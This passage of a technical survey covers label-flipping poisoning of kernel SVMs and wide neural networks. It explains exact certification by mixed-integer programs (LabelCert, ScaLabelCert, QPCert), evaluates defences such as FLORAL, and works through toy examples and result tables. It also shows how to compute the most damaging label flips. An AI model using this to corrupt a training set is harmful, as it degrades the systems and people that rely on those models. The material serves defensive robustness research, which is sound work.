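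The condition on $\alpha$ is the hard part, because it is itself an optimisation. LabelCert replaces it with the KKT conditions of the dual. For an SVM without a separate bias, these are

$$y'_if(x_i)-1=u_i-v_i,\qquad u_i\alpha_i=0,\qquad v_i(C-\alpha_i)=0,$$

with $0\le\alpha_i\le C$ and $u_i,v_i\ge0$. The number $u_i$ is the amount by which a point's score exceeds the margin, and $v_i$ is its hinge loss. Only a reserve point can have a positive $u_i$, and only an error point can have a positive $v_i$.

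This replacement does not change the solution. The dual is convex, and for every labelling there is a point strictly inside its bounds, such as $\alpha_i=C/2$ for all $i$, so the KKT conditions hold at $\alpha$ if and only if $\alpha$ is optimal. Several vectors $\alpha$ may be optimal, but they all give the same $w$, so the score does not depend on which one a solver finds. Mei and Zhu had also replaced an SVM with its KKT conditions, but they used a gradient method to find an approximate solution.

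Products of unknowns still stand in the way of an exact solution. LabelCert removes them one kind at a time. The objective contains $\alpha_iy'_i$, the coefficient of training point $i$ in $w$. Call it $c_i$ and require

$$-\alpha_i\le c_i\le\alpha_i,\qquad\alpha_i-C(1-y'_i)\le c_i\le C(1+y'_i)-\alpha_i.$$

These inequalities force $c_i=\alpha_i$ when $y'_i=1$ and $c_i=-\alpha_i$ when $y'_i=-1$. Linear inequalities can reproduce the product $y'_i\alpha_i$ exactly because $y'_i$ takes only two values.

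The first KKT condition contains $y'_if(x_i)=\sum_jy'_ic_jK_{ij}$, where a label again multiplies a continuous variable. LabelCert introduces $R_{ij}$ for $y'_ic_j$ and uses the same trick:

$$-C(1+y'_i)\le R_{ij}+c_j\le C(1+y'_i),\qquad-C(1-y'_i)\le R_{ij}-c_j\le C(1-y'_i).$$

That makes $n^2$ new variables. Using one variable for each whole product $y'_if(x_i)$ would also be exact, but it would give the solver weaker bounds during the search.

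The last products are $u_i\alpha_i$ and $v_i(C-\alpha_i)$. Two binary variables per point, $s_i$ and $t_i$, take their place:

$$\alpha_i\le C(1-s_i),\quad u_i\le M^u_is_i,\qquad\alpha_i\ge Ct_i,\quad v_i\le M^v_it_i.$$

Setting $s_i=1$ forces $\alpha_i=0$ and makes the point a reserve point. Setting $t_i=1$ forces $\alpha_i=C$ and makes it an error point. If both are zero, the point lies exactly on the margin. The constants $M^u_i$ and $M^v_i$ have to be large enough not to exclude any real solution, and Sabanayagam and colleagues note that finding such constants is usually prohibitively difficult in bilevel problems. Here it is easy, because no coefficient exceeds $C$ in size. The score at $x_i$ therefore lies within $\pm C\sum_j|K_{ij}|$, and

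$$M^u_i=C\sum_j|K_{ij}|-1,\qquad M^v_i=C\sum_j|K_{ij}|+1$$

are valid. They are also the smallest constants that this bound on the scores allows.

The attacker's problem is now a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which the objective and all constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. Each of the $n$ labelled points has one binary variable for its label and two for its set, which gives $3n$ in total. The method is exact for any kernel, because no step involved an approximation and flipping labels does not change the inputs, so the kernel values are constants. The program does not contain $w$, which is infinite-dimensional for a Gaussian SVM.

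The published program covers neither a bias absorbed into $w$ nor a separate bias $b$. Absorbing the bias into $w$ only requires replacing $K$ with $K+1$. A separate bias would add the linear constraint $\sum_ic_i=0$ and a product $y'_ib$, which could be handled in the same way given a bound on $b$.

In the four-point example with $C=1$, a budget of one flip and the input 1.5, the program has 12 binary variables. The clean classifier scores this input at $-0.591$. The program's optimum flips the label at 1 and has coefficients $c=(-1,\,1,\,0.436,\,0.725)$. The points at 0 and 1 have $t_i=1$ and hinge losses of 0.612 and 0.539, while the other two lie on the margin. The minimum is $-0.731$, so the poisoned classifier scores the input at $+0.731$ and the prediction is not safe. An attacker could also find this flip by training on all five allowed labellings, but the program becomes useful when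 there are too many to try.

### A proof and an attack from one calculation

The optimum gives ordinary labels, and a victim who trains on them gets exactly the score that the program computed. These labels are therefore the strongest attack on that input, and their optimality proves that no stronger one exists.

A solver keeps the best labelling it has found so far. It also computes a bound that no labelling can beat, by letting some of the binary variables take fractional values. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* that if the solver runs out of time, the best solution so far is still a working attack and the bound is still a valid, though possibly pessimistic, guarantee. Existing attacks can also give the solver a good starting point. For example, an attacker could pass it the flips from PGA and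 learn how far they are from the best.

Sabanayagam and colleagues don't make that comparison for PGA or the other SVM attacks. It might be feasible on the smallest data set that Zhao and colleagues used, which has 130 points, and it would help explain the seven odd cases.

### One prediction or the whole test set

In a certificate for one input, the attacker can choose the flips for that input alone. But the victim usually trains once and then classifies many inputs, so a real attacker has to use the same flips against all of them. A second version of LabelCert handles this case by adding a binary variable for each test input, equal to 1 if the prediction changes, and maximising the sum of these variables. With $T$ test inputs, there are $3n+T$ binary variables in total.

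The two versions can give very different results. In the four-point example at $C=1$, a single flip can change the prediction for any input on the line. Flipping the label at 0 changes it for inputs up to 0.5, flipping the label at 1 changes it for inputs from 0.5 to 2, and the other side is symmetric. A certificate for individual inputs therefore can't guarantee any prediction. If the test set is the four training inputs, each flip changes only the prediction at the flipped point, so the other three stay the same. The share of guaranteed predictions is therefore 0% under the first version and 75% under the second.

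### The link to neural networks

Sabanayagam and colleagues developed LabelCert to study neural networks, which it reaches through a particular kernel. The neural tangent kernel of a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ is

$$K(x,x')=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\rangle\big],$$

where the average is over the random starting values of the parameters. Each gradient lists how much the network's output would change if one changed each parameter slightly. If two inputs have a large kernel value, a training step that raises the output on one of them also raises it on the other.

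In an ordinary network these gradients change during training, but they change less as the hidden layers become wider, and in the limit of infinite width the kernel stays fixed. The network then behaves like a linear classifier whose feature map is the gradient. Training it on the hinge loss with a penalty on the squared length of its last layer's weights gives the same predictions as an SVM that has no bias term and uses the neural tangent kernel. A certificate for that SVM is therefore an exact certificate for the infinitely wide network.

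For a network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units, the two outputs differ by an amount of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with a probability that approaches 1 as $w$ grows. Going from a thousand units to a million reduces this quantity only about sixteenfold. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that the constants in such bounds are unknown, so the owner of a particular network can't calculate whether a certificate applies to it. Someone who uses an actual kernel SVM doesn't have this problem, because the certificate is exact for a data set of any size.

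### What LabelCert found

The experiments use graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network from the nodes' features and links. A typical task is sorting research papers by topic, where the links are citations. Such tasks suit LabelCert because very few nodes have labels. Most two-class tests used only 20 labelled nodes, ten per class, so a 5% budget allows one flip.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that no attacker could change when the attacker must use one set of flips against the whole test set. The citation data come from Cora-ML, reduced to its two largest classes, and the blog data are links between political blogs. Each test set has 50 nodes. The simplified graph network is a graph convolutional network without its nonlinear step, and the plain network ignores the links.

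| Labels flipped, out of 20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, graph convolutional network | 86 | 56 | 47 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 8 |
| Citations, simplified graph network | 89 | 63 | 50 | 46 | 45 | 42 | 8 |
| Citations, plain network | 66 | 44 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 34 | 17 |
| Blogs, graph convolutional network | 73 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 4 |
| Blogs, simplified graph network | 96 | 90 | 68 | 45 | 42 | 42 | 2 |

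On the citation data, the certificate for individual inputs protected none of the graph networks' predictions against four label flips, while the certificate for the whole test set still protected over 40%.

Surprisingly, the attack on the graph convolutional network plateaus on the blog data. An attacker who has already flipped two labels gains almost nothing from flipping four more. The simplified network falls to about the same level, but only after four or five flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues found that a denser graph can produce a plateau, but they leave the cause open. The level of the plateau suggests that a few flips may be enough to make the classifier predict the same class for every node. This would change the predictions for one class and leave the rest, a little under half, unchanged, as in the table. To change those as well, the attacker would have to reverse the classifier,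 which takes many more flips. The four-point example behaves like this at first, since flipping both negative labels makes the SVM predict positive everywhere.

Flipping one label can lower a graph convolutional network's accuracy by 50% on the karate club network, a well-known small social network. In a six-class test on the citation data set Citeseer, with 120 labelled papers, the same kind of network classified 66% of papers correctly without an attack. Only 10.7% were both classified correctly and safe from one flip, and none were safe from two. The last two figures are for an attacker who can choose separate flips for each paper.

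The most robust network varied with the data set and the budget. The experiments used neural tangent kernels and, in one additional test, a linear kernel, but did not test the Gaussian kernel.

Computation time grows quickly with problem size. Certifying one prediction on the two-class citation data took seconds to minutes. Certifying 50 predictions together took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days in rare cases, even with only 20 labelled points and 110 binary variables. Solving a MILP is NP-hard, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* puts the practical limit of LabelCert at a few hundred training points, far fewer than the 4,601 emails in Spambase.

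For problems with several classes, Sabanayagam and colleagues also tried a faster method that bounds each class's score separately, as if the attacker could flip different labels for each class. On Citeseer, its results were within one percentage point of the exact certificate's. On the full Cora-ML data, where the exact certificate was too slow to compute, the faster method took about 20 minutes per paper.

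### Why changed features are harder

The same approach is no longer exact when the attacker changes the training inputs. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) treated this case earlier with a method called QPCert. The attacker can change the features of some training points by a limited amount but can't change labels, so the labels are constants and the kernel values $\tilde K_{ij}$ are unknowns. The KKT conditions then contain the products $\alpha_j\tilde K_{ij}$, in which both factors are continuous, so the trick that relies on two-valued labels doesn't work.

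QPCert instead computes a lower limit $L_{ij}$ and an upper limit $H_{ij}$ for each kernel value, and replaces the product with a new variable that has to satisfy

$$\alpha_jL_{ij}\le Z_{ij}\le\alpha_jH_{ij}.$$

This allows each kernel value to vary independently, whereas moving a real input changes its kernel values together. Suppose an attacker can move the point at 1 in the four-point example by up to 0.1. Its kernel value then lies between 0.546 and 0.667 with the point at 0, and between 0.110 and 0.164 with the point at 3. Moving the point to the right lowers the first value and raises the second. QPCert also allows both values to be at their upper limits, although no single position of the point gives both.

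QPCert's program covers every real attack and some impossible ones, so a positive minimum still proves that a prediction is safe. A negative minimum is inconclusive because the worst case may be one of the impossible attacks. Gosch and colleagues compared their guarantees with a gradient attack that differentiates through SVM training. The guarantees nearly matched the attack's results for small changes to the features, but the gap widened as the changes grew.

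Sosnin and colleagues avoid both this relaxation and the assumption of infinite width by writing out the training process itself. They turn every gradient step into constraints, for a fixed starting point and a fixed order of the data. The resulting program contains products of continuous variables, which their solver handles directly, so it covers changed features as well as flipped labels, but it is even harder to solve. They tested it on a linear SVM with nine polynomial features and 100 training points from two interlocking crescents. Within an hour, the solver proved its answer optimal only for up to five flips, and for six or more it could only give a bound. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100, too many to check comfortably by slowly retraining on each, but five flips is still far below the budgets of 20% or 30% in the attack experiments.

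### When every dual variable equals C

Most of the work in LabelCert goes into tracking how $\alpha$ responds to the flips. With strong enough regularisation it doesn't respond at all. The method ScaLabelCert, from *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, rests on the following theorem. For an SVM without a separate bias, if

$$\sum_j|K_{ij}|\le\frac1C\quad\text{for every training point }i,$$

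then $\alpha_i=C$ for all $i$ solves the dual problem, whatever the labels are.

To prove it, take the derivative of the dual objective with respect to one variable. For any labels $y'$ and any $\alpha$ within the bounds,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha_i}\Big(\tfrac12\alpha^\top Q'\alpha-\sum_j\alpha_j\Big)=\sum_jy'_iy'_j\alpha_jK_{ij}-1\;\le\;C\sum_j|K_{ij}|-1\;\le\;0.$$

Raising a dual variable therefore never increases the objective, which training minimises. Any allowed $\alpha$ can be turned into the vector with $C$ in every position by raising its variables one at a time, so that vector is optimal. The quantity $C\sum_j|K_{ij}|-1$ is also LabelCert's constant $M^u_i$, the largest amount by which a score could exceed the margin. When it is zero or negative for every point, no score can exceed the margin under any labelling.

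The prediction for an input $x$ is now a weighted vote over the training labels, where each label's weight is the kernel value between its training point and $x$. The constant $C$ scales every score equally, so it does not affect the predictions.

The attacker can change the prediction at $x$ with the fewest flips by flipping the labels with the most support first. Let $a_i=\operatorname{sign}(f_0(x))\,y_iK(x_i,x)$ be the support that training point $i$ gives to the clean prediction, and let $S$ be the sum of all the $a_i$. Flipping a set $F$ of labels changes the sum to $S-2\sum_{i\in F}a_i$, so the prediction changes when $\sum_{i\in F}a_i>S/2$. No set of $k$ points has a larger total than the $k$ points with the most support, so the smallest number of flips that works is the smallest $k$ for which the $k$ largest values add up to more than $S/2$. Sorting the values takes time proportional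 to $n\log n$.

In the four-point example, the largest row sum of the kernel matrix is about 1.75. At $C=0.5$ the limit is 2, so the theorem applies. For the input 1.5, the calculation is

| Training point | Label | Kernel value with 1.5 | Support for the negative class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-$ | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 1 | $-$ | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 3 | $+$ | 0.325 | $-0.325$ |
| 4 | $+$ | 0.044 | $-0.044$ |

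The clean score is $-0.419$, and the supports add up to 0.839. To change the prediction, the attacker must flip labels whose supports total more than half of that sum, or 0.419. The point at 1 has a support of 0.882, so flipping its label is enough and raises the score to $+0.463$. Flipping the label at 0 instead would leave the prediction negative.

A prediction becomes safer when more points support it. Adding the two negative points at 0.5 from the earlier example raises the largest row sum to 3.81, so $C$ has to be at most 0.262. For the input 0.5, the supports are 1, 1, 0.882, 0.882, $-0.044$ and $-0.002$, which sum to 3.72. The largest support is below half of that sum, 1.86, but the two largest together are above it. The attacker therefore needs two flips to change the prediction, which is certified against one.

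In this regime, the fixed-$\alpha$ gradient of Zhao and colleagues is exact, and so is their formula for $w$ after any number of complete flips. Sorting finds the best flips for a single score, but it doesn't necessarily find the flips that change the most predictions in a test set or maximise the cosine with an objective model. The cosine depends on the length of $w$, which still depends on how the flips combine.

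With several classes, the victim trains one SVM per class and picks the class with the highest score. If the kernel values are equal, relabelling a point from the predicted class to a rival reduces the gap between their scores twice as much as relabelling a point from a third class to that rival. For each rival, the attacker sorts the possible reductions and counts the flips needed to close the gap, then chooses the rival that needs the fewest. If a third class overtakes both first, the prediction has still changed, so the minimum over all rivals remains exact.

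### CIFAR-10 and the price of a small C

Sorting makes exact certificates possible for data sets much too large for LabelCert. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, ScaLabelCert certified some correct predictions even when the attacker could flip 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total. An earlier defence by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, which trains many classifiers on separate parts of the data and combines their votes, certified none beyond 500 flips. These figures assume that the attacker can choose different flips for each test image, as in LabelCert's first version, so a single poisoned training set would do less damage than they suggest.

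The classifier behind this result is simple. Its inputs are features from SimCLR, a method that learns to describe images without using labels, so label flips can't affect them. The network on top is infinitely wide but has only one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation. Apart from a possible constant, its neural tangent kernel is a multiple of the linear kernel. With equal dual variables, the classifier in effect compares an image's features with the sum of the features in each class. The experiment is good evidence that the calculation scales, but it is little evidence about how a Gaussian SVM with a flexible boundary would behave.

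How small $C$ must be depends on the scale of the kernel. For the kernel used on the MNIST digits, values of $C$ up to the order of 100 were small enough. Every row of a Gaussian kernel matrix has a 1 on the diagonal and positive numbers elsewhere, so the theorem can never apply at $C=1$, the value used in the two-dimensional tests of Xiao and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues. With a fixed kernel width, the row sums also grow in proportion to the number of training points, so the permitted $C$ shrinks. Absorbing a bias lowers the limit on $C$ further because it adds 1 to every kernel value. In the four-point example, the limit drops from 0.57 to 0.17. With a separate bias the theorem fails, because equal dual variables violate $y'^\top\alpha=0$ unless the two classes have the same number of labels.

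A small $C$ can also reduce accuracy. When all the dual variables are equal, even points that the SVM classifies easily affect the boundary. At $C=1$, the two extra negative points at 0.5 are reserve points and the boundary stays at 2. At $C=0.25$, they have the same weight as all the others, and the boundary moves to about 2.25, towards the smaller class. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, accuracy was constant for all values of $C$ below the threshold, as it must be. The paper describes this accuracy as competitive with that at larger values, but acknowledges that such a small $C$ may not be best for clean data.

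Kernel regression avoids the restriction on $C$. It fits the labels with a squared loss, like the least-squares SVM, so its coefficients are a fixed matrix times the labels. ScaLabelCert replaces the kernel values $K(x_i,x)$ with the entries of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(x)$, where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training points and $\lambda$ sets the regularisation strength. Sorting then gives the exact worst flips at any $\lambda$. However, the defender has to compute and invert the full kernel matrix, and just storing it would take 20 gigabytes for CIFAR-10. Tests of this version on unsplit data covered only the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. An exact certificate also doesn't make a model robust. With weak regularisation, a few flips were often enough to change a regression model's prediction.

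The theorem's proof applies to each point separately, so it still helps when an SVM has an intermediate $C$. If a point's row sum is below $1/C$, its dual variable equals $C$ under every labelling, even if other points' dual variables vary. At $C=0.6$ in the four-point example, this holds for the points at 0 and 4 but not for those at 1 and 3. LabelCert's program could then fix $s_i=0$ and $t_i=1$ in advance for the points at 0 and 4 and search over fewer binary variables. The time saved on real data would depend on how many points have few close neighbours.

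## Defences that use the dual variables or the kernel matrix

A small $C$ sets the same low limit on every training point's influence, but the owner of the data may not want to regularise that strongly. Three published defences let the owner choose $C$ freely and change something else the attacks rely on. One alters the matrix $Q$, another limits the largest coefficient in the sum that defines the classifier, and the third, FLORAL, flips labels during training.

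### Correcting the kernel matrix for expected flips

In 2011, Biggio and colleagues proposed training on the average of the matrices that random flips would produce. Suppose that someone flips each label independently with probability $\mu$. The factor $1-2z_i$ in the contaminated label $y'_i$ then averages $1-2\mu$. For two different points the flips are independent, so the average of $y'_iy'_j$ is $(1-2\mu)^2y_iy_j$. On the diagonal, the label multiplies itself and the product is always 1. The corrected matrix is therefore

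$$\bar Q_{ij}=(1-2\mu)^2\,y_iy_jK_{ij}\quad(i\ne j),\qquad \bar Q_{ii}=K_{ii}.$$

With $\rho=(1-2\mu)^2$, the quadratic part of the dual becomes

$$\tfrac12\alpha^\top\bar Q\alpha=\tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\alpha^\top Q\alpha+\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_iK_{ii}\alpha_i^2.$$

The last term penalises the squares of the dual variables. For a given total, a sum of squares is smallest when all the terms are equal, so the penalty spreads weight over more points and leaves fewer reserve points. Without a bias, a point now keeps $\alpha_i=0$ only if its score in the direction of its label is at least $1/\rho$, instead of 1.

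In the four-point example with $\mu=0.1$, every off-diagonal entry shrinks to 64% of its original value, and the clean dual variables change from $(0.528,\,0.793,\,0.793,\,0.528)$ to $(0.693,\,0.806,\,0.806,\,0.693)$. At $\mu=0.5$ the off-diagonal entries vanish and every dual variable equals 1 or $C$, whichever is smaller. The classifier then weights every training point equally, as an ordinary SVM does when $C$ is small.

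More even weights do not always make a label flip less harmful. When the attacker flips the label at 1, the uncorrected SVM gives the input 1.5 a score of $+0.731$, and the corrected one gives it $+0.795$. The weights of the points at 0 and 1 are at the limit $C=1$ in both cases, so the correction changes only the weights of the two points on the right. With $C=100$, the correction lowers the score from 1.47 to 1.08, but the prediction is still wrong. The correction mainly helps when the SVM would otherwise use very large dual variables to fit contradictory labels.

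Results against real attacks are mixed. In the 2012 tests described earlier, the 2011 correction withstood random flips but not ALFA. Demontis and colleagues tested the correction in their 2017 paper on the infinity-norm SVM, using 60 training points from two overlapping Gaussian classes. It raised the error on clean data from 3% to 5%. When alfa-tilt flipped 18 labels, the correction lowered the error from 60% to 48%, which is about the same as guessing.

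They also point out that the owner needs a reliable estimate of how many labels might be wrong. Their own settings for the correction are unclear, because they describe it by the variance $S=\mu(1-\mu)$, which cannot exceed 0.25, yet test $S=0.5$. Perhaps they meant $\mu=0.5$.

A deeper problem is that the correction assumes the flips are independent. An attacker chooses flips for their combined effect, but the correction averages over all the patterns chance could produce, most of which do little harm.

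### Limiting the largest coefficient

The infinity-norm SVM of Demontis and colleagues limits the largest coefficient directly. It keeps the representer form $g(x)=\sum_ic_iK(x_i,x)+b$ but replaces the squared length of $w$ with the size of the largest coefficient:

$$\min_{c,\,b}\;\max_i|c_i|+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-y_ig(x_i)\big).$$

This is a linear program. Making one coefficient larger than the rest increases the first term, but raising the others to the same size does not, so the solution tends to use many points equally. The coefficients $c_i$ can be positive or negative, and their signs need not match the labels. Because the objective does not use the length of $w$, the method also works with similarity functions that are not valid kernels.

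The justification is a theorem by Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor, which shows that certain regularisers are equivalent to training against the worst small changes in the inputs. If the changes are limited in total absolute size, the matching regulariser is the largest coefficient. Demontis and colleagues treat each row of the kernel matrix as an input and a few label flips as a small change to those inputs. But a flip is not small, because without a bias, reversing the label of point $i$ has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of every kernel value in its row.

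A direct calculation gives the size of the resulting guarantee. Reversing one label changes the hinge loss of a fixed classifier by at most

$$2|g(x_i)|\le2\max_j|c_j|\sum_jK_{ij}.$$

If $1/C$ is at least twice the sum of the flipped points' row sums, the training objective divided by $C$ is an upper bound on the classifier's loss on the original labels. In the four-point example, $C$ must be about 0.285 or less for this condition to hold whichever single label is flipped. With $C=0.285$ and the label at 1 flipped, the bound is 3.56 and the actual loss is 2.16. A classifier that always returns zero has a loss of 4, so the bound is valid but nearly useless.

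The infinity-norm SVM did better in experiments than this bound would suggest. On the same 60 points with 18 flips, it had 15% error, against 38% for a least-squares SVM, 48% for the kernel correction and 60% for the standard SVM. The test set had only 40 points, so these errors correspond to 6, 15, 19 and 24 mistakes. On clean data, the infinity-norm and standard SVMs both had 3% error. The comparison used $C=0.01$ for the infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs and $C=1$ for the other two. $C$ has different meanings in different objectives, but a standard SVM with a small $C$ would have been a useful control.

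Demontis and colleagues then tested six public data sets, including ionosphere, heart and sonar, at four values of $C$ and with up to half the labels flipped. The infinity-norm and least-squares SVMs did best at low $C$ and were the most secure against both random flips and alfa-tilt, although the best $C$ varied between data sets. Their last test used about 12,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless PDF files, described by how often each file called each of 736 JavaScript functions. The infinity-norm SVM also had the highest accuracy under alfa-tilt on these files. They do not name the kernel in the paper, so these results may not apply to the Gaussian kernel.

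*Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) handles wrong labels by limiting how much loss a badly misclassified point can contribute, instead of evening out the weights. The limit leaves few support vectors. With up to 10% of the labels in each class flipped at random, the method stayed more accurate than the hinge-loss and least-squares SVMs on two data sets, breast-cancer and australian.

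That is encouraging for accidental errors, but an attacker can make the clean points have larger losses than the poisoned ones. In the six-point version of the example, which has two extra negative points at 0.5, suppose the attacker flips the labels of both extra points. After training, the flipped points have a loss of about 0.73, while the neighbouring clean points at 0 and 1 have losses of 1.17 and 1.26. A learner that discounts points with high losses would discount the clean points first.

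### FLORAL's simulated attacker

FLORAL flips some labels during training to prepare the model for label flips by an attacker. Melis Ilayda Bal, Volkan Cevher and Michael Muehlebach introduced it in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025). Adversarial training usually perturbs inputs instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) does this for logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel and finds that it makes the model more robust to altered inputs, but not to wrong labels.

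In FLORAL's game, the model picks $\alpha$ and a simulated attacker responds with flipped labels $\tilde y$:

$$\min_\alpha\;\tfrac12\alpha^\top\tilde Q\alpha-\sum_i\alpha_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tilde y^\top\alpha=0,\quad0\le\alpha_i\le C,$$

$$\text{where }\tilde y_i=y_i(1-2u_i)\text{ and }u\text{ maximises }\sum_i\alpha_iu_i\text{ over all choices of }k\text{ flips}.$$

Here $\tilde Q_{ij}=\tilde y_i\tilde y_jK_{ij}$. The attacker tries to maximise the sum of the flipped points' dual variables. This objective is not the negative of the model's, so the game is not zero-sum. Bal and colleagues reject the zero-sum version because hinge loss is only a proxy for the error rate, and because an attacker maximising it would target points far from the boundary, which they consider easy to spot.

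Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. Rank the training points by their current dual variables and take the top $B$.
2. Flip the labels of $k$ of them, chosen at random. The experiments use $B=2k$.
3. Compute the gradient of the dual, $\tilde Q\alpha-\mathbf 1$, and subtract $\eta$ times it from $\alpha$ to get $a$.
4. Project $a$ onto the constraints by setting $\alpha_i$ to $a_i-\nu\tilde y_i$, cut to the range from 0 to $C$, with the number $\nu$ chosen so that $\tilde y^\top\alpha=0$.

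The dual variables start at zero, so the first round is ordinary training. The flips change after a single gradient step, so the model never fully fits any one set of flipped labels.

If the data are already poisoned, the simulated attacker will sometimes flip a wrong label back. Bal and colleagues found that this restored 25–35% of the poisoned labels in the interlocking crescents described earlier. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how many correct labels the simulated attacker also flipped. In the largest setting tested, $k$ was 25% of the training set, so choosing points at random would also have restored a quarter of the poisoned labels.

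### What the convergence theorem leaves out

The paper proves that the algorithm is locally stable. If $\alpha$ starts close enough to an equilibrium and the step size is small enough, it stays close and converges to that equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair $(\alpha,\tilde y)$ in which $\alpha$ solves the dual for the labels $\tilde y$ and $\tilde y$ is the attacker's response to $\alpha$.

The theorem assumes that an equilibrium exists, but the four-point example with $C=1$ and $k=1$ has none. If the attacker flips the label at 0, the point at 1 is the only negative point left. The constraint $\tilde y^\top\alpha=0$ then makes its dual variable equal to the sum of the other three, so it is the largest. The attacker responds by flipping the label at 1 instead. The point at 0 is then the only negative point and has the largest dual variable, so the attacker switches back. The same cycle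 occurs with the two positive points.

The proof also requires no ties in the dual variables, so that the attacker's choice does not change near the equilibrium. But ties are common, since every error point has $\alpha_i=C$. The analysed attacker always takes the top $k$ points, while the algorithm picks at random from the top $B$.

One step of the proof needs repair. It uses the largest difference in any dual variable as the distance, and the claim is that a gradient step shrinks this distance when $\eta$ is small. With a Gaussian kernel, the proof's bound guarantees this only if each point's kernel values with all the other points add up to less than 1, which is false for any dense data set. The projection can also nearly double the largest difference, and the proof does not account for this. Euclidean distance avoids both problems when the training points are distinct, so the local result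 still holds.

Another proposition shows that the algorithm converges from any starting point if a condition on $k$, the step size and the gap between the $k$-th and next-largest dual variables holds. The experiments do not meet this condition. On the crescents, with 500 training points and step sizes of at most 0.0007, it would require $k$ below 0.1, but the smallest $k$ tested was 5. Neither result implies anything about accuracy under attack, even where the algorithm converges.

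### Accuracy under attack

The most useful results for a Gaussian SVM come from the crescents dataset, with $C=10$ and $\gamma=1$. The table gives the mean final accuracy (%) on clean test data over five runs. Curie removes suspicious points by clustering, relabelling replaces labels that differ from those of the nearest neighbours, and K-LID uses the local geometry of the data to give suspicious points less weight.

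| Attack and share of labels flipped | Plain SVM | Kernel correction | Curie | Relabelling | K-LID | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 88.1 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Furthest from a linear boundary, 10% | 90.0 | 86.8 | 90.7 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 |
| Furthest from a linear boundary, 25% | 71.7 | 69.3 | 69.7 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 76.8 |
| alfa, 10% | 89.3 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 95.4 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
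| alfa, 25% | 75.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |
| alfa-tilt, 10% | 88.6 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| alfa-tilt, 25% | 72.2 | 72.3 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 82.4 |

FLORAL loses almost no accuracy on clean data and is the best defence against all three attacks at 25% poisoning, though its lead under alfa is small. At 10% it has no clear advantage. Relabelling beats it by five points under alfa, and the 2011 kernel correction matches it under alfa-tilt. But at 25% the correction is no better than a plain SVM, even though Bal and colleagues set its $\mu$ using the true poisoning level.

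The FLORAL paper also reports the highest accuracy reached during training, which makes FLORAL look stronger. Under alfa-tilt at 10%, for example, accuracy peaked at 97.1%. A victim without clean test labels would not know when to stop training, so the final accuracy is a fairer measure.

Early stopping probably affects all the SVM results. The plain SVM was trained with the same small gradient steps, and a dual variable whose gradient stays at $-1$ rises by at most 0.35 in 500 rounds. The dual variables therefore probably never reached their nominal limit of $C=10$, so these models were more strongly regularised than SVMs trained to convergence with that limit.

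On the film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL reached 86.4%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the plain Gaussian SVM. Most of the improvement over RoBERTa therefore came from the switch to an SVM rather than from FLORAL's simulated attacker. FLORAL's gain over the plain SVM was larger on images of handwritten 1s and 7s. When alfa-tilt flipped 25% of those labels, FLORAL reached 78.8% and the plain SVM 71.3%.

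### Do large dual variables mark the most damaging flips?

FLORAL's simulated attacker targets the points with the largest dual variables, whereas the alfa-tilt attack of Xiao and colleagues prefers reserve points.

Bal and colleagues also poisoned the handwritten digits by flipping labels at random among the points with the largest dual variables, so the digits allow a direct comparison. The table gives the plain SVM's final accuracy in percent.

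| Labels flipped | 5% | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the largest dual variables | 97.4 | 92.0 | 74.1 |
| By alfa-tilt | 98.0 | 97.0 | 71.3 |

Targeting large dual variables did more damage than alfa-tilt at a 10% budget, but alfa-tilt did slightly more at 25%. This may be because a small budget does more damage near the clean classifier's boundary, while a large one can change predictions across whole regions far from it.

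Neither rule is reliable by itself. In the six-point example, the pair of flips at 0.5 that ruins the left side involves two reserve points, which a ranking by dual variables places last.

A dual variable measures how much a point contributes to the classifier with its current label. But the damage from flipping that label depends on the weight the point gets after the flip and on which other points lie nearby. When $C$ is small enough to make all the dual variables equal, as in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, ranking points by their dual variables gives no information.

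### Attackers who know the defence

The published tests do not establish how well these defences would work against an attacker who plans for them. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect knowledge of the SVM, but do not describe recomputing the label flips for each defended classifier. Bal and colleagues generate their attacks using other models or general rules, and acknowledge that FLORAL may perform worse in other attack scenarios.

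The kernel correction is the easiest to attack on its own terms. It multiplies parts of $Q$ by known constants, so the exact search for the worst flips needs only a small change. The first KKT condition in LabelCert's program becomes

$$\rho\,y'_if(x_i)+(1-\rho)K_{ii}\alpha_i-1=u_i-v_i,$$

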